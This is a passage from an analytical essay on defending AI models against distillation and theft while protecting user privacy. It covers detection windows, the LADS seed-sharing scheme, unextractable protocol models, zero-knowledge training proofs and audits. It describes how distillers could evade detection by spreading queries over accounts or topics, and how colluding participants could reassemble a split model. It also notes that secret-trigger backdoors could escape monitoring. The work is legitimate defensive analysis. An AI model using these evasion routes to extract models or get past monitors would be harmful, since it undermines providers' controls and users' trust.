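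A provider could probably store only averages instead of individual requests. The detector's score is essentially the squared distance between two averages of embeddings that have each gone through a fixed transformation. A few thousand numbers can approximate each transformed embedding, so the provider could add each request's numbers to a running total for the account and then delete the request. A total over 1,500 requests mixes them together, much as a large batch mixes training texts, and the provider could add noise to get a differential privacy guarantee. The experiments did not test this version, and the noise would make small attacks harder to detect.

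A provider needs a long record of requests mainly to catch attackers who hide their requests among ordinary ones. In tests on five of the 14 combinations, the detector flagged nearly every window in which the attacker had sent at least half of the requests, whatever the window's size. When the attacker had sent only 5 percent, it flagged 74.4 percent of windows of 1,500 requests but 1.2 percent of windows of 100.

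Attackers who use many accounts create a harder privacy problem. In the July campaign that OpenAI reported, the average user sent only four prompts, too few to detect the campaign from any single account's record. A window of queries from all customers could show that someone is distilling the model, but not which accounts to block. To find them, a company has to link accounts through details like payment methods and IP addresses. Anthropic describes a network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Investigating that network would also collect data about those customers, who may only have wanted access to Claude.

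Anthropic shares the technical indicators it finds with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across all of these companies. Two companies could use secure multi-party computation to find payment cards that appear on both their lists of suspects without showing each other the rest.

Several of the signals that the agencies recommend monitoring contain no text, such as how much an account uses relative to its subscription and whether a new account immediately uses the maximum. The hospitals could start with these and examine requests only from accounts that look suspicious. This would greatly reduce the loss of privacy for most customers but not eliminate it, because linking accounts is meant to reveal who is behind them.

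### Altering the answers

The agencies also advise AI companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. This protects the model's secrecy but reduces the integrity of its answers, and some honest users will get altered answers too.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's detection systems have a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. With a million honest users, the effect of a 0.1 percent rate depends heavily on what it is a percentage of.

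| What the 0.1% rate applies to | Honest users affected, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Each user, tested once | 1,000 |
| Each user, tested monthly for a year | About 11,900 |
| Each request, with 100 requests per user | About 95,200 |

The last two rows assume that errors are independent. If the system keeps wrongly flagging the same unusual customers, it affects fewer people, but each of them repeatedly gets altered answers. Even in the first row, if there are also 1,000 distillers and the system catches them all, half of the people it flags are honest.

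Anthropic's system can block honest requests, and Radar Digital reports that customers may have to pay for them anyway. But a customer can see that a request was blocked and complain, while a doctor who gets a subtly altered discharge summary may never know. The agencies say that distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so an alteration subtle enough to pass those checks would probably get past a busy doctor too.

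Restricting what the model reveals may be a better approach. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that its new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that these methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning and that the company measured the reasoning tokens extracted. The company can count only extraction it recognises, so the true reduction could be smaller. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest users of one way to check how the model reached an answer.

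### Giving different accounts the same answer

Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a method, LADS, that tries to hinder distillers without making anyone's answers worse. It relies on the fact that a language model chooses its tokens partly at random. The computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer. Normally every request gets a new seed. LADS chooses it differently:

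1. The provider sorts possible requests into thousands of narrow topics, using embeddings.
2. For each account, it counts the requests on each topic.
3. It derives the seed from the topic and the count, using a secret key.

An account's first request about a given fractions problem uses the seed for "this problem, 1", its second uses the seed for "this problem, 2", and so on. A customer with one account therefore gets independent answers with exactly the usual probabilities. But if a distiller asks the question once from each of 50 accounts, all 50 requests use the same seed, and the distiller gets the same answer 50 times.

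If K accounts each send T requests, the error from limited data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under LADS, if the requests cover only N topics, the corresponding term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT). With 1,000 accounts and 10 topics, this term is √(1,000/10) = 10 times larger than normal. The full error bound also has terms for imprecise topics.

In the main experiment, a large model, Qwen3.5, answered ten versions of each question, and smaller student models trained on its answers. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent.

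| Test | Student | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

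LADS removed between 19 and 44 percent of the students' improvement, so it slowed the copying but did not stop it. To allow for sorting errors, requests on the same topic shared a seed only 70 percent of the time in these tests, and perfect sorting might have removed more of the improvement.

The experiment also favoured LADS. There was about one topic for each original question, so the method mainly removed the benefit of getting ten different solutions to the same problem. A distiller could instead ask ten times as many different questions, once each, and LADS would have little effect. It also has no effect on a distiller who always has the model choose the most likely token, because those answers aren't random.

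Diao and colleagues acknowledge that a distiller could evade the method by sending similar requests from the same account. They consider this difficult because the distiller would have to work out the provider's secret topics, but a rough guess might be enough. If the distiller used one account only for questions about fractions and another only for questions about triangles, the two accounts would rarely share a topic, however the provider had defined the topics.

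The claim that honest users lose nothing assumes that each of them has one account and that they don't compare answers. If three doctors with separate accounts ask the same question to check whether the model is consistent, they may get the same mistake three times and take it for agreement. Diao and colleagues mention a similar problem for researchers who evaluate a model from many accounts, and recommend giving them separate access. LADS can also reduce users' privacy, because it needs a permanent count of how often each account has asked about each topic. With thousands of narrow topics, this count could reveal that someone keeps asking about HIV treatment.

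### Training a model that nobody holds

In basic federated averaging, each of the five hospitals has the whole model and could sell it or give it away. In an open network of strangers, the contributors to a large project might not recover the cost of training, because few people have a reason to pay for access to a model that every contributor can copy.

One way to keep a model secret is to divide its layers among the participants, as in shared inference. But a participant who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names could eventually collect all the parts. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* by changing the parts over time, so that parts collected at different times don't fit together. They work at Pluralis Research, which builds systems for collaborative training, so they have a commercial interest in its success.

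Suppose the first part of a model multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. The holder of the first part picks a random number, say 2, and tells the holder of the second. The first part becomes 12, the second becomes 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. Both then forget the 2. Next time they pick 3, and the parts become 36 and 5/6. A thief who stole the first part when it was 12 and the second when it was 5/6 has a model that multiplies by 10 instead of 30.

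Real layers use matrices instead of single numbers. For Llama 3.2 1B, each change multiplies one side by a random matrix with about four million entries and the other side by that matrix's inverse. Participants know the latest matrix, so they can convert a part by one step. New participants must therefore wait two steps to get a part.

The measured overhead is low. With a change every 30 seconds, running Llama 3.2 1B took about 3 percent longer and used 0.1 percent more network traffic and 10 percent more GPU memory. Training took 1.6 percent longer and used less than 1 percent more memory. After 10,000 changes, the finished model's predictions were almost the same, as long as the participants kept a high-precision copy of the weights. GPT-2 models trained with the method performed as well as normally trained ones. But all the tests ran on a single machine, so they don't show how the system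 handles slow connections. Participants also can't use AdamW, the usual optimizer, because it stores squared gradients, which lack the signs needed for the conversion.

### How much collusion the design resists

A thief needs every part from within three consecutive steps. If the thief controls a share p of the machines, and the network runs R copies of each of S parts, the probability of success within T steps is

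1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(3R)]^S)^(T−2)

This formula assumes that the network assigns machines to parts at random in every step. The table shows its results for a thief with 1 percent of the machines and a model split into ten parts that change every 30 seconds.

| Copies of each part | Chance of stealing the model |
|---|---|
| 3 | About 1 in 40,000 in a year |
| 10 | About 78% in a year |
| 100 | About 60% in any 90 seconds |

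More copies let more people contribute and protect against machines that drop out, but each copy also gives a thief another chance. Long and colleagues say R must stay small, though they expect it to be between 3 and 100. Letting machines keep the same part, as they recommend, would make theft much harder than the formula suggests. They also assume an honest majority, but the table shows that this is far from sufficient under random assignment, since 99 percent of its machines are honest.

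A thief might also collect parts that don't fit together and train them to work together. In tests with Llama 3.2 1B, this took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train an equally good model from scratch. That would deter most thieves, but the result covers only one small model, and a better method might need less computation.

Repeated inputs may be the bigger weakness. If the same text passes through the network at two times, a thief who sees the hidden states both times can calculate the missing matrix. Long and colleagues argue that such attacks are impractical and easy to block. This seems plausible during training, when the network can avoid repeating a text, but a public service has to let customers send the same long prompt twice.

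The design protects the model but not the training data, which Long and colleagues expect to be public in many cases. If the five hospitals split their model this way, the hospital with the first part would receive the others' notes as plain text. The changing matrices would also add little protection, because five known members who each keep one part don't rejoin under false names, and the model is then safe unless all five collude.

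### Proving how a model was trained

The hospitals might promise patients that they left out the notes of anyone who objected and added enough noise for differential privacy. If the weights are secret, patients have to trust that both claims are true. A zero-knowledge proof could replace some of this trust.

1. Before training, the hospitals publish commitments to the notes, the starting weights and the random seed. A commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about the data but makes it impossible to swap the data later.
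2. They train the model and publish a commitment to the final weights.
3. They produce a proof that the agreed training program, run on the committed data, gives exactly those weights.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the notes or the weights.

Proving that someone added noise requires an extra precaution, because a cheating hospital could choose noise close to zero. Two parties can prevent this by jointly choosing the seed that generates the noise. For example, hospital A commits to the number 37 without revealing it, and the server replies with 85. The seed is their sum, which is 22 if numbers wrap around at 100. Hospital A can't steer the result, because it committed before it knew the 85. The server doesn't know the 37, so it can't work out the noise and subtract it. Hospital A then proves that the update it sent includes the noise from that seed. In central differential privacy,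 a server could use the same method to prove to users that it added the noise.

The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computation than the work it covers. A proof that a hospital clipped its whole update and added noise has to cover only a few operations per parameter. But protecting individual notes requires clipping each note's gradient, so the proof must also cover how the hospital computed those gradients, which is most of the training.

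Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The smallest GPT-2 model that Long and colleagues trained had 124 million parameters and used 1.9 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A computer that could prove a billion operations per second would need about 45 years to prove them all. Many computers could share the work, but leading models need far more operations.

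Checking random steps would take less computation. The hospitals could commit to the weights after every step, and an auditor could then demand proofs for 300 steps chosen at random. If the hospitals had cheated in 1 percent of the steps, the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance of catching them. But if they had cheated in only one step out of 10,000, the chance would be 3 percent, and one step may be enough to train the model on a few forbidden notes.

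Even a complete proof covers only what the hospitals committed to. It can't show that the notes are accurate. Without a proof of the earlier training, it also can't show that the starting weights were never trained on the notes of patients who objected. It doesn't show that the model answering customers is the one in the proof either. The hospitals would need a separate proof for each answer, or a trusted hardware enclave that can show which model it is running.

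### Open weights and private inspection

Publishing the weights lets anyone examine what the model has learned. For example, researchers needed open weights to find that alignment training had left much of the memorised text in Llama 3.1 405B. Outsiders can usually study a commercial model only through its answers. Providers have also restricted access to log-probabilities to prevent customers from copying the last layer, which makes memorisation harder to measure.

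Open weights do not prove how a developer trained a model. An outsider can test whether a particular note seems to have been in the training data, but the test can miss notes, and outsiders can run it only on notes they have. Checking the training also requires the data and the code, which the hospitals can't publish.

Openness also conflicts with privacy when a model is trained on private data. Anyone with the weights could search for memorised notes that an outside user would almost never see, and could undo the model's refusal training by fine-tuning it. The hospitals could not take the weights back if someone later found a better attack. If a model is trained only on public text, the main loss from openness is commercial.

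The hospitals' best option is probably to let a few independent auditors test the model on the hospitals' own machines, with full access to its output probabilities but no permission to take the weights away. The public would have to trust the auditors, and the hospitals would have to trust them not to leak anything. But the auditors could run real tests for memorisation without exposing the model or the patients to everyone.

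A model is harder to inspect if nobody holds all of it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and publish measurements of its behaviour. This could catch common problems, but it would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. The holders of all the parts could agree to assemble the model for an auditor, but then they could also steal it.
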